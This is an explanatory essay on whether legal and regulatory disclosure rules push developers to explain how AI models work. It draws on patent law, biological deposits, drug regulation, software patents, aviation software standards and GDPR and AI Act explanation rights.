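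European applicants for machine-learning patents may rely on explanations, but the EPO also accepts mathematical proof or experimental data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, section G-II, 3.3.1 of the EPO's Guidelines, requires more than bare assertions but not comprehensive proof.

Supplying data usually takes the least extra work because most developers have to test a model before selling it and so already have the accuracy figures. Explaining the internal computation requires a separate research project, even for the small adding network, and that project may fail. Mathematical proof is realistic for some properties, such as a monotonic constraint built into a model, but rarely for accuracy on real data.

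Start-ups can be an exception. Murgitroyd's *Plausibility and AI* points out that early-stage applicants often have not yet trained the model, so they have no results to submit. They may have to rely on an explanation about the world instead, such as why vibration should reveal a worn machine part. They can't explain the model's internal mechanism, because there is no trained model to examine.

### A claim to every network that finds a fault

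Suppose an applicant claims every neural network that detects a cracked bearing in an electric motor from sensor readings. The applicant has trained ten networks of different designs on vibration recordings, and all ten work. No court has ruled on a claim like this, so the analysis below is based on an analogy with the antibody cases.

The ten examples would clearly support claims to those ten designs and to variations that an engineer could expect to work. They are weaker evidence about the whole class than they look. A method that fails one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time, and these ten were not a random sample. The claim would also cover a rival who, much like Edison with his bamboo, built something different: a network that finds cracks from the motor's electric current. An engineer would learn very little about that network from ten vibration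 networks.

The applicant can reasonably reply that training adjusts the parameters toward the right answers rather than trying values at random. If engineers who follow the applicant's instructions reliably get a working vibration network, the applicant could probably claim vibration networks in general without explaining why any of them works.

Now suppose the applicant has also examined how the networks detect cracks. Each time a ball in the bearing rolls over the crack, it makes a click, and the clicks repeat at a rate set by the bearing's dimensions and the motor's speed. All ten networks measure the strength of the vibration at that rate. If the applicant disables this computation, they can no longer find cracks. If the applicant adds clicks at the right rate to a recording of a healthy motor, they report a crack.

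This could plausibly be a general quality. An engineer could use it to predict that a microphone will work as a sensor if it picks up the clicks, and that a network will fail if its recordings are too coarse to capture them. The applicant could cite it to argue for a claim that goes well beyond the ten designs.

The explanation still would not support a claim to every network that finds cracks. Ten networks may share a feature that an eleventh lacks, just as networks trained to do modular addition sometimes learn different algorithms. If a competitor's network detects cracks by the heat they produce, the click rate does not explain how that network works. A claim limited to networks that use the click rate would be safer. The applicant would still have to teach engineers how to train such a network, since they could recognize the feature in a finished network without knowing how to produce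 it.

An applicant might get much of the benefit without interpretability research. A mechanical engineer could calculate the click rate from the bearing's geometry and include it in the application without examining the networks. Interpretability research would add most when the networks had found a regularity that nobody in the field knew about.

### Reasons to keep the mechanism out

An inventor can also keep an invention secret instead of applying for a patent. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing, and any resulting patent expires 20 years after filing. A trade secret has no fixed term, but it doesn't protect its owner against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently. Secrecy therefore works best for inventions that are hard to figure out from the product. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells only the outputs gives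 competitors very little to study.

The mechanism may be the part an applicant has most reason to hide. Anyone who read about the click rate could write a short program to measure it without a neural network, and so avoid infringing a claim that covers only networks. The applicant can patent the training recipe and leave out the explanation, which the law does not require. Seymore adds that a fuller disclosure can hurt the inventor's later applications for improvements by making the improvements look less new.

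Seymore's second incentive would address this silence by giving researchers a complete defence against infringement if they experimented on a patented invention to discover its mechanism and planned to publish what they found, unless the patentee had already disclosed the mechanism. US law gives researchers almost no such defence today, because the Federal Circuit held in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) that even academic research can infringe. The defence would be less useful for a model on a private server, because it would allow outsiders to study the model without giving them a copy.

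An applicant who doesn't explain why an invention works may also get a narrower patent. Price (2015) made this argument about opaque medical models in *Describing Black-Box Medicine*. Some of these models produce a rule that a person can write down but not understand, for example that patients whose 30 characteristics fall within 30 particular ranges respond well to a treatment. Price argued that the inventor could patent the rule, because a doctor could apply it, but only narrowly, because nobody would know which of the 30 ranges could change without making the rule fail. Explaining the mechanism might show which ranges could change and so support a broader patent.

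Price thought that models whose rule stays hidden inside a neural network would face a harder test, because the inventor could not describe the process at all. The inventor might deposit a copy of the model, as applicants do with some biological materials, or claim only a model made by a stated process from a stated dataset. The second kind of claim would not cover someone who got the same result another way. Price concluded that patents would provide only a weak incentive to develop such models, but acknowledged that this partly assumed courts would treat them like biotechnology and not like software. In *Kirti*, the US Board accepted an ordinary description of training, which suggests that at least some applicants will get the more lenient treatment given to software.

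Applicants also have reason to leave out the mechanism because it makes a patent harder to enforce. A patent owner usually can't see how a competitor's model reaches its predictions. An article on the legal-news site Mondaq advises applicants to define a model by features that are easy to detect, such as its inputs and outputs, its type or its training data. The article adds that applicants may misunderstand their own models. They may believe that a model recognises people by their anatomy, but "can you be sure?" Good interpretability research could answer that question for the applicant's model, but it would not give the applicant access to anyone else's. The owner of a patent on networks that use the click rate would have to prove that a competitor's network uses it too, probably without being able to examine that network's parameters before suing.

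## What did disclosure rules change in biotechnology?

Biotechnology companies were patenting things they could not fully describe decades before anyone tried to patent a trained model. For example, a chemist who finds a soil microbe that makes a new antibiotic can describe the microbe's appearance and what it feeds on. But nobody can build a living cell from a written description, and another chemist digging in the same field may never find the same strain. The patent would then explain how to make the antibiotic from a microbe that only the inventor has.

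US courts let inventors solve this problem by depositing a sample. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), a case about antibiotics made by a microbe, the applicants had placed a culture in a public collection. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals accepted the deposit as a way to meet the disclosure requirements. The USPTO treats a deposit as a supplement to the written application, so applicants must still describe whatever they can. It doesn't require a deposit if someone with ordinary skill in the field could obtain the material from a description of where it lives.

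Later disputes concerned when the deposit had to be made. An examiner rejected Robert Lundak's claims involving a human cell line (cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) because he deposited it only after filing his patent application. The Federal Circuit sided with Lundak in *In Re Robert L. Lundak* (1985), and US applicants may now make the deposit at any time before the patent issues. Many other countries require it before filing, according to the USPTO's *2406 Time of Making an Original Deposit*.

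An inventor who wanted patents in several countries might also have had to make a separate deposit in each. The Budapest Treaty of 1977, which began operating in 1981, removed that burden. Its members must recognise a deposit in any collection approved by the World Intellectual Property Organization, according to the patent office's manual, as reproduced in BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 2402*.

A deposit gives outsiders the organism itself, much as publishing a model's parameters would give them the model. A scientist who receives the culture can grow it and collect the antibiotic without knowing which genes are responsible, and the inventor may not know either.

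### What happened when samples became easier to get

The effect of access to materials on science is hard to measure because researchers tend to deposit materials that are already in demand. Articles about these materials would be cited more often than others even if depositing them made no difference.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, got around this by studying materials that changed hands after the research was published. They found 108 articles whose materials had suddenly moved from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the world's largest public library of living research material. They matched these with 108 similar articles whose materials stayed as accessible as before, then compared how citations to the two groups changed.

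MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations to articles rose by 57 to 135 percent after the articles' materials moved into collections. The increase was 70 percent for articles in leading biology journals and 116 percent for those in lesser-known journals. The economists estimated, in a calculation they acknowledge is rough, that such collections cut the cost of each additional citation by a factor of ten, mainly because scientists can start from the original material instead of recreating it.

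Access may not explain the whole increase, because the ATCC also certifies what it distributes. Certification mattered because, between the 1960s and the 1990s, dozens of supposedly distinct cell lines turned out to be contaminated with HeLa cells, which all descend from one patient's cancer. Lesser-known journals gained more, which fits the idea that scientists trusted their results more once a reputable collection held the material.

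This is good evidence that sharing materials leads to more follow-on research. It is weaker evidence about patent deposits, since these materials came from journal articles and reached the ATCC when collections moved, not because an inventor wanted a patent. Citations also don't show whether anyone learned how the material works, since a biologist can cite a cell line after using it only as a tool.

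### Do scientists learn anything from patents?

Patents disclose mostly text, which helps only if somebody reads it. According to The Scientist, John Walsh and colleagues surveyed biomedical researchers in late 2004 and found that only 5% of academic bench scientists regularly checked for patents related to their work. But people check for patents mostly to avoid legal trouble, and scientists can learn from a patent without checking regularly.

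A survey of nanotechnology researchers in late 2010 measured learning from patents more directly. About a fifth of the 1,078 people contacted replied, and three-quarters of those worked in universities. Of the 211 who gave usable responses, 64% had read at least part of someone else's patent for their research. Most of these readers looked for technical information, and 60% of those who did found something useful. But only 38% of patent readers thought that they or another researcher could recreate the invention without further information, and several of those added "sometimes". One respondent complained that inventors leave out the "subtle tricks" that make a procedure work.

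The physicist Vera Sazonova, who had built an early device from a vibrating carbon nanotube, reviewed four patents and applications on similar devices. She thought the earliest, filed before her work was published, would have shown her that others had the same idea but would not have solved any of the problems she met in the lab. Another was "purely speculative", although it contained a useful calculation. A third described a device its inventors had made and tested, but most of its text came from their own journal articles.

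Four documents read by one person are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because inventors who file before building anything haven't yet run into the practical problems that later researchers most want help with.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) cites Lisa Larrimore Ouellette's 2017 survey work as evidence that inventors consider patents an important source of technical knowledge. Researchers in biotechnology and chemistry turn to patents more than those in other fields, and few researchers avoid reading them for fear of legal liability.

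### Publishing applications sooner

Hegde and colleagues looked at what inventors did when a change in the law made patents public earlier, rather than relying on what people say in surveys about their reading.

The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, it began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on or after 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had signed a letter opposing early publication, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions. Congress allowed applicants to opt out of early publication if they gave up patent protection abroad.

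Many inventors file for the same invention in the US and Europe, and since 1977 the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months. Hegde and colleagues could therefore compare 316,563 US applications, filed between 1998 and 2003, with their European counterparts. Each pair describes the same invention, so the comparison controls for the invention's quality, and the new law affected only the US application.

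After the change, later patents cited the US applications 14.7% more often over ten years, relative to their European twins. Early citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. Applicants abandoned fewer applications, and very similar patents became less alike, which suggests that inventors were duplicating less of each other's work. Companies in the fields with the slowest patent grants, where the law brought publication forward the most, increased their research spending. A company whose applications became public about 16 months sooner than another's raised its spending by around 4% relative to the other company. In the published version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about 1.5 years on average, compared with two years in the working paper.

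American inventors could have read the European twin all along, which is a problem for the design. If some did, the true effect of disclosure is larger than the estimate. Hegde and colleagues argue that inventors mostly notice patents from their own country's office, and they have some evidence. The effect was larger when they used twins published in Japanese, which fewer Americans can read, and smallest for applications that already appeared in a single international repository. Citations also rose most in the fields where applicants most often opted out, so early publication seems to have mattered most where inventors valued secrecy.

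It is less clear who was reading, a question the blog Written Description (2018) raised about an early draft. Patent lawyers choose many citations, and they search old applications for legal reasons. In *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth studied the same law and also found more citations, but the effect was particularly strong in patents filed by firms of patent attorneys. The citing patents did not come from a wider geographical area than before, and their technical fields were slightly closer to those of the patents they cited. Baruffaldi and Simeth concluded that faster publication mainly informs people who are already paying attention and able to use the information.

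Lawyers therefore probably added some of the extra citations. That explanation fits the rise in research spending less well, and another study also found evidence of less duplication. Lück and colleagues found that examiners rejected fewer applications for overlapping with earlier patents after the change, according to a summary by Hegde and colleagues for CEPR, a network of economists.

The law required inventors to disclose sooner but not to write anything new, so the gains came from spreading the same instructions earlier. These gains support prompt disclosure, but they don't show whether inventors would have learned even more from an explanation of why each invention worked.

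### What drug companies tell regulators

Drug companies have to disclose far more to regulators than to patent offices, but even regulators don't require them to explain how a drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug on evidence that it is safe and effective, mostly from controlled trials in people. If nobody knows how the drug works, FDA rules require the company to state that on the label. The label for modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake, states that its mechanism is unknown.

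Companies still study mechanisms because the knowledge can help them choose doses, predict side effects and find the next drug. The approval rule itself mostly rewards them for good trials.

Regulators and medical journals have put more effort into making those trials honest. A researcher who measures ten outcomes and reports the best one can make a useless drug look effective. If the outcomes are independent and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is

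$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Trial registration deals with this by making researchers name their main outcome in a public registry in advance. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers in earlier decades could have presented as their main result.

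That is a huge drop, but Kaplan and Irvin had no comparison group of trials exempt from registration, so almost any other change around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary heart treatment had improved, leaving new drugs less room to help, and companies may have kept the most promising candidates for their own trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither the use of placebos nor industry sponsorship explained the trend. The twelve trials with other positive results make it likely that registration caused a good part of the drop, though these data can't show how much.

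Compliance with the related duty to publish results was poor for years. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due on ClinicalTrials.gov by September 2019 under US law. Researchers had reported results for 64% of the trials, and for only 41% within the one-year deadline. The FDA had the power to fine those who failed to report but had not used it.

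A researcher can register a trial's main outcome in advance and report the result honestly without knowing why the drug works. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a model's tests and pass mark before running them, then report the results honestly, without knowing how the model works.

### Recipes that only the regulator sees

Biological drugs, or biologics, are large molecules such as antibodies that companies make in living cells. Changing the cells' nutrients or temperature, or the way the company purifies the product, can change the drug. A competitor who wants to sell a close copy needs to know a lot about the process that is not in the patent or the published molecular sequence.

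Price and the patent scholar Arti Rai argued in 2016 that manufacturers keep much of this process secret even after patenting the drug and winning approval for it. Patent law doesn't require a commercial production process, which often doesn't exist yet when the company files. US inventors are supposed to disclose the best method they know of at the time, but since a 2011 reform, failing to do so has not been grounds for invalidating a granted patent.

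The approval file is much more detailed because the FDA needs to know how the company makes the drug. The FDA then has to protect that information as a trade secret. The public gets a safer product, but competitors have to work out the process themselves, which Price and Rai see as a barrier to both cheaper copies and better manufacturing methods.

A company can give a regulator detailed manufacturing instructions without the public learning anything from them. Even the full file would not always explain why the process works, because the company may have found a certain temperature by trial and error and know only that it works.

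### Depositing a model's weights

Price suggested that the inventor of an opaque medical model might deposit a copy of it, as biologists deposit microbes. The copy would consist of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the software needed to run them. The US has no procedure for this, and the USPTO says the deposit rules are "intended to relate to biological material".

Model weights would be easier to deposit than cells in several ways. A file doesn't need to be fed or frozen, and every copy is exact. Researchers could use a checksum to confirm that they had received the right model, so a mistake like the HeLa mix-up would be easy to catch.

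Outsiders could run a deposited model on their own test cases, adapt it to related tasks and examine its internal workings. Fuentes and colleagues could study the adding network in this way because its makers had released a copy. If Furman and Stern's results carried over to models, deposits would lead to a lot of such follow-on work, especially on models from little-known developers.

But depositing a model's weights would not replace a description of its training. Unlike a deposited microbe, which gives whoever grows it the means of production, a set of weights is only the finished product. Someone who copied the weights couldn't retrain the model on newer patients or find out whether its training data left out children. The weights also wouldn't have supplied the training data missing from the cardiac-output application.

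A deposit would also support only a narrow claim. Depositing ten networks would give the public only those ten, just as Amgen's 26 sequences gave it only 26 antibodies. There don't seem to be reliable figures on how antibody applicants have changed their claims since the Supreme Court ruled against Amgen. They can comply without learning more biology by claiming only the sequences they have tested or, as Teva did, a medical use. An applicant with a trained model could narrow a claim just as easily.

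If patents required public deposits of models, many companies would probably choose not to seek them. A rival who copies a drug has to sell it openly, where the patent owner can buy and test it, but a rival who copies a model can keep it on a private server. The owners of the most valuable models would therefore have good reason to rely on secrecy, and the collection would consist mostly of less valuable models.

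Europe's deposit rule is milder because an applicant can ask that samples go only to an independent expert until the patent is granted. Limiting access to experts would protect an AI model better than a public download, but it would lose most of the benefit that Furman and Stern measured, which came from letting any laboratory order the material.

Even with public access, nobody would have a duty to find out how the model works. US researchers who wanted to try might still need the legal defence that Seymore proposed.

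## What did disclosure rules change in software?

Biologists deposit microbes because a written description can't fully specify them. Source code, the text that a programmer writes and a computer turns into instructions, does specify everything a program does. An inventor could attach it to a patent application, but US courts have never generally required this.

### Why patents rarely include the code

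The patent in the Federal Circuit's *Northern Telecom, Inc. v. Datapoint Corp.* (1990) covered an early terminal for entering business data. An operator typed into a form on the screen, and the terminal checked the entries and saved them on a tape cassette. The patent did not include the terminal's program. The district court held many of the claims invalid because a programmer would have to experiment too much to write the missing software.

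The Federal Circuit reversed that part of the ruling. Experts for both sides had testified that an experienced programmer could write a suitable program without unreasonable effort. It didn't matter to the court whether every programmer would work out the details the same way.

The patent's owner did lose some claims, but for withholding information about the tape. The application recommended ordinary audio cassettes, while the company was buying tape made to its own specifications. Until the 2011 reform, an inventor who concealed the best method they knew could lose the patent.

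In *Fonar Corp. v. General Elec. Co* (1997), General Electric argued before the Federal Circuit that Fonar's patent violated the same "best mode" rule by omitting software. The patent covered a way for a medical scanner to take images at several angles in one scan, and the inventors had left out two programs they considered the best means of doing it. One inventor testified that the code ran to several hundred pages and worked only on Fonar's machines, so a description of what the software had to do would be more useful. The court agreed, holding that a description of the software's functions is generally enough and that applicants need not supply flow charts or source code.

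This is reasonable when the programming is routine. In *Northern Telecom* the court quoted an older decision, *In re Sherwood*, which said that programming can demand great inventiveness or only "the droning use of clerical skill". The inventive part is working out the mathematics that leads from the input to the output. Someone who already has all three has only clerical work left.

The general rule in *Fonar* requires an applicant to disclose only the software's functions. An applicant could name the input and the output, leave out the mathematics, and still have a valid patent unless a challenger proved that the missing part was hard to work out. A challenger can sometimes prove this. The court in *Northern Telecom* contrasted its case with an earlier one in which the missing program took one and a half to two person-years to write.

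### Patents on results

In *Software Patents and the Return of Functional Claiming*, Lemley (2013) argued that lenient courts had let software companies patent goals. A drug company has to claim a particular drug. It can't claim "an arrangement of atoms that cures cancer" and then sue anyone who finds a cure. But Lemley wrote that many software patents effectively claimed any computer that achieved a stated result.

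Congress had tried to prevent this in 1952. Under what is now section 112(f) of the Patent Act, an applicant may claim a "means for" doing something, but the claim covers only the method described in the patent and its equivalents. Lemley showed how easily an applicant could avoid this limit. A claim to "means for calculating an alarm limit" covers the calculation described in the patent. If the applicant instead wrote "a computer programmed to calculate an alarm limit," courts would treat the computer as a physical structure and decide that section 112(f) did not apply, so the claim would cover every way of doing the calculation.

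Patent drafters had already moved away from the limiting words "means for". Crouch (2013), in *Means Plus Function Claiming*, found the phrase in well under 10% of published applications, down from about a quarter a decade earlier. Gugliuzza (2016), in *Early Filing and Functional Claiming*, cites later figures from Crouch showing that the share of issued patents using "configured to" rose from less than 5% in the mid-1990s to nearly 30%. The Federal Circuit encouraged the change in 2004 by announcing a "strong" presumption that section 112(f) did not apply to a claim without the word "means", though "means for" had been in decline since about 1996.

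Lemley cites a study of litigated patents, by Colleen Chien and Aashish Karkhanis, which found that 40% of the software patents with functional claims described the invention only in functional terms. The rest included at least some code or structure. Litigated patents are an unusual group, and Lemley is not a neutral observer, since he has represented companies sued over software patents. But the examples in the article come from real claims, including one covering software for detecting credit-card fraud.

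Early court decisions had also cast doubt on whether anyone could patent an algorithm, so applicants avoided mathematics and described their programs in ordinary English. Lemley quotes the legal scholar Robin Feldman's example of an applicant who writes "applying a statistical model" instead of giving the formula. The vaguer wording may broaden the patent's coverage even though it discloses less.

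### *Williamson* and the missing algorithm

In *Williamson v. Citrix Online, LLC* (2015), the full Federal Circuit abandoned the "strong" presumption. The patent described a virtual classroom that connected a presenter with a distant audience. One group of claims included a "distributed learning control module" for receiving messages, relaying them and coordinating the streams of data.

The court decided that a skilled person would not recognise "module" as the name of a definite structure and that the word was a stand-in for "means", so section 112(f) applied. It then looked in the patent for an algorithm, or series of steps, for coordinating the streams. The owner pointed to two drawings, but they showed only what the presenter would see on the screen. The court held the claims invalid because the patent disclosed no algorithm to limit them to.

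The owner's expert had testified that a skilled person who read the patent would know exactly how to program the computer. Similar testimony had saved the data-entry patent in 1990, but the question there was enablement, which depends on whether a skilled reader could build the invention. The testimony failed here because section 112(f) limits the owner to what the patent actually describes, and a reader's skill can't make up for a missing description. Applicants still don't have to supply code, since the required algorithm can be a formula, a flow chart or ordinary prose.

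IPWatchdog's *One Overlooked Consequence if Congress Discards Alice* (2019) measured the effect of *Williamson* in district courts. In the three years before the decision, litigants argued 104 times that section 112(f) should apply to a claim without "means for", and won 25 times, or 24%. In the next three years, courts issued 171 opinions on the question, although new patent suits fell by 26%. The success rate rose by 75%, which implies that about 42% of the arguments succeeded. An easier test would normally attract weaker arguments, so the higher success rate suggests that judges changed their approach.

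Winning this argument only brings a claim under section 112(f), where it may survive in a narrower form. McCarter & English's *Has Functional Claiming Functionally Changed Since Williamson v. Citrix*, a law firm's review of district court decisions, concluded that the ruling had not yet played a major role in eliminating issued patents.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from courts that considered the same claim before and after the ruling. Gugliuzza describes a case against Apple over a "backup/recovery module". The judge rejected Apple's argument under section 112(f) in February 2015, then accepted it that October and held the claim invalid because the patent gave no algorithm for creating a backup.

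But in a case about wireless devices, a "processing module" survived both times. The claim described how the module checked a transmission. The owner's expert summarised this as finding a code number in the message, retrieving a stored number and comparing the two. A claim to a car's "crash avoidance system" survived because it mentioned parts such as a camera, a lens and a housing on the windscreen.

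Gugliuzza concluded that applicants could draft around *Williamson* by adding a few generic details. The owner of the virtual classroom patent might have succeeded by writing that the module receives data from one computer over a network and relays it to another. This wording would disclose more than before, but a programmer would learn almost nothing from it.

Lemley hoped that narrower claims would encourage inventors to build and test their software before filing. These figures measure the wording of patents and the outcome of lawsuits, so they can't show whether inventors did so. The rulings gave programmers no reason to make the programs themselves easier to follow.

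### Code that other researchers can run

Scientific journals can require code as well as a description, because an editor can refuse to publish a paper until the code arrives. In 2011 *Science* adopted a weaker rule that left authors to supply code on request. Victoria Stodden, Jennifer Seiler and Zhaokun Ma tested that rule in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018) by trying to get the data and code behind 204 papers published under it. They obtained materials for 44% of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%.

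*Management Science*, a business journal, began requiring authors to disclose data and code in 2019. Miloš Fišar and colleagues recruited more than 700 reviewers to check nearly 500 articles from before and after the change (*Reproducibility in Management Science*, 2024). Only 12% of the earlier articles came with replication materials, and reviewers could largely reproduce 55% of those, or about 7% of all the earlier articles. They could largely reproduce 68% of the articles published under the new rule.

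Most of the remaining failures had to do with access. Reviewers could not get all the data for 29% of the later articles, a common problem with confidential or commercially licensed data. When they had the data and could run the software, they largely reproduced the results of more than 95% of the articles. Most of the earlier articles had no materials for outsiders to check, so failing to reproduce them does not mean their results were wrong.

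*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asked authors in 2019 to submit code but did not require it. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half the year before to about three-quarters. Sharing code was already becoming more common in the field, so the request may not explain the whole increase.

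These rules probably change how researchers work. Researchers who expect strangers to run their code have a reason to record which software versions it needs and to replace manual steps with a script. But a reviewer, like the student retraining the adding network, can rerun a script without understanding the method.

### Lists of software components

Most programs contain components written by other people, and a company may not know every component in the software it uses. Log4j, for example, is a free component that records a program's activity. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in it in December 2021, companies had to search their systems for it. A software bill of materials is meant to make that search easier. It lists a program's components with their versions and suppliers, and shows how they depend on each other.

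A US executive order of May 2021 promoted these lists for software sold to the federal government. In 2022, the White House budget office issued an instruction that allowed, but didn't require, agencies to demand the lists. It withdrew that instruction in January 2026, leaving agencies to decide what evidence of security to request.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of products with digital elements to compile a machine-readable list of each product's software components. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must show the list to regulators on request but need not publish it, and it has to cover only the top-level components. If a payroll program uses a web component that in turn uses Log4j, the list could name the web component and omit Log4j.

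Even the tools that compile the lists are unreliable. Sheng Yu and colleagues tested four popular ones on 7,876 open-source projects in *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024). The tools missed components and often disagreed about the same project.

A company can run such a tool on a finished program without changing its code, so the duty to list components is mostly paperwork. The Act's other duties are more likely to affect the product. Manufacturers may not sell a product with a known exploitable vulnerability, and they must fix any found later. The list helps them find the component they need to replace.

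### Aircraft software: a reason for every line

Aircraft makers face a much more intrusive duty. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, sets out a way to show aviation regulators that software is safe enough to fly. Its requirements depend on how serious a software failure could be, from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety.

At the stricter levels, engineers first break down what the aircraft system must do into detailed software requirements. They write code to meet those requirements and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They then design tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests execute. If the tests miss some of the code, the engineers must find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement. If the code serves no purpose, they have to remove it.

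Level A also requires engineers to test the logic inside each decision. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground, the pilot has pulled the lever and the engine is ready. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but the engineers need only four tests. In the first, all three conditions are true. In each of the others, one condition is false, which shows that it can change the decision by itself. A decision of this kind with *n* conditions needs *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ, so ten conditions need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

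This adds work for aircraft software engineers while they are still writing the code. Every extra branch needs a requirement, a trace and more tests, and an independent reviewer may check them before the aircraft can fly. By contrast, a patent lawyer can describe a program after it is finished, and a company can scan one for components on the day it ships. Researchers who must share their code are in between, since they often tidy it only once a paper is ready.

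It is harder to say whether aircraft code became simpler. The standard requires developers to adopt coding rules, which can limit how complicated an expression may be, and unnecessary code is expensive to keep. But aircraft have also come to rely on far more software, and engineers can sometimes make the tests easier to pass by rearranging the code. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (Ajitha Rajan, Michael Whalen and Mats Heimdahl, 2008) compared programs that split their logic into small steps with programs that expressed the same logic in longer expressions. Tests that fully covered the first kind often did not fully cover the second.

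Tests can cover a neural network's code without checking its logic. The code that runs the adding network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, so testing a single sum, such as 100 plus 50, would execute almost every line. That test would provide very little information about the 200,000 parameters that determine the answers, and no engineer could trace one of those parameters to a requirement.

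The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore proposed a different kind of evidence for machine learning, called learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper, a developer would define the system's operating conditions and show that the data represent them. The developer would also control the training process, test the model on separate data, and check that the version installed in the aircraft still performs as it should. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed guidance.

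EASA also wants systems to be explainable, to a degree that depends on what engineers, accident investigators and pilots need to know. This is much less demanding than requiring a reason for every parameter. A developer could meet the core of learning assurance with evidence about the data, the training and the model's behaviour, without knowing how the network computes its answers.

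## Do rights to an explanation reach inside the model?

The explanations EASA wants are for engineers, accident investigators and pilots. But someone whose application a computer has refused may need an explanation that helps them get the decision changed. In the EU, their main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

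People need information to do that, and Article 15(1)(h) requires the company to give them, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to describe the significance and expected consequences of the processing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that only a recital mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

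The word "solely" also left a gap. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) mostly closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court held that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

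### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The Austrian customer who was refused the €10-a-month phone contract had already won her case before it reached the CJEU. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a federal court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough about her score. The company had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her also showed very good credit standing, but its actual profiling apparently rated her unable to afford €10 a month. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but officials decided that the company had done enough. She sued again, and a Vienna court had to determine exactly what information the company had to give her.

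An expert appointed by that court said Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

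The CJEU instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism" and of the result. Because the right is meant to let people contest a decision, the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every computational step meets that standard. A company whose system is complicated must still find a simple way to explain the procedure it "actually applied".

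The Court's own example suggests that this requirement does not extend to the model's internal mechanism. It said the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, as in "we would have approved you if your income had been €5,000 higher". A company can produce one by changing the inputs and watching the output, without knowing anything about what happens inside the model.

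The words "actually applied" are stricter, because they rule out a clear explanation of some other calculation. If Dun & Bradstreet had used one procedure for the score it sent the customer and another for the score it sent the phone operator, it would have to explain the second, since that score counted against her.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule, because a regulator or court must examine the disputed material and weigh the interests in each case.

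The expert's list suggests that the model may have been fairly simple. A formula that assigns one value to each interval of each factor sounds like a points table, which a person could follow on paper. If so, the customer lacked an explanation because the model was secret, not because it was hard to interpret, and a company that switched to a more interpretable model but still refused to describe it would gain nothing under this ruling.

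### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to reject someone. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the software company must give the employer instructions that cover the program's capabilities and limits and help the employer interpret its output. Under Article 86, the employer, as the deployer, owes the rejected applicant a "clear and meaningful" explanation. The applicant has no claim against the software company under either article. So in practice the employer can explain only what the software company has told it or what it can find out by testing.

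Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output.

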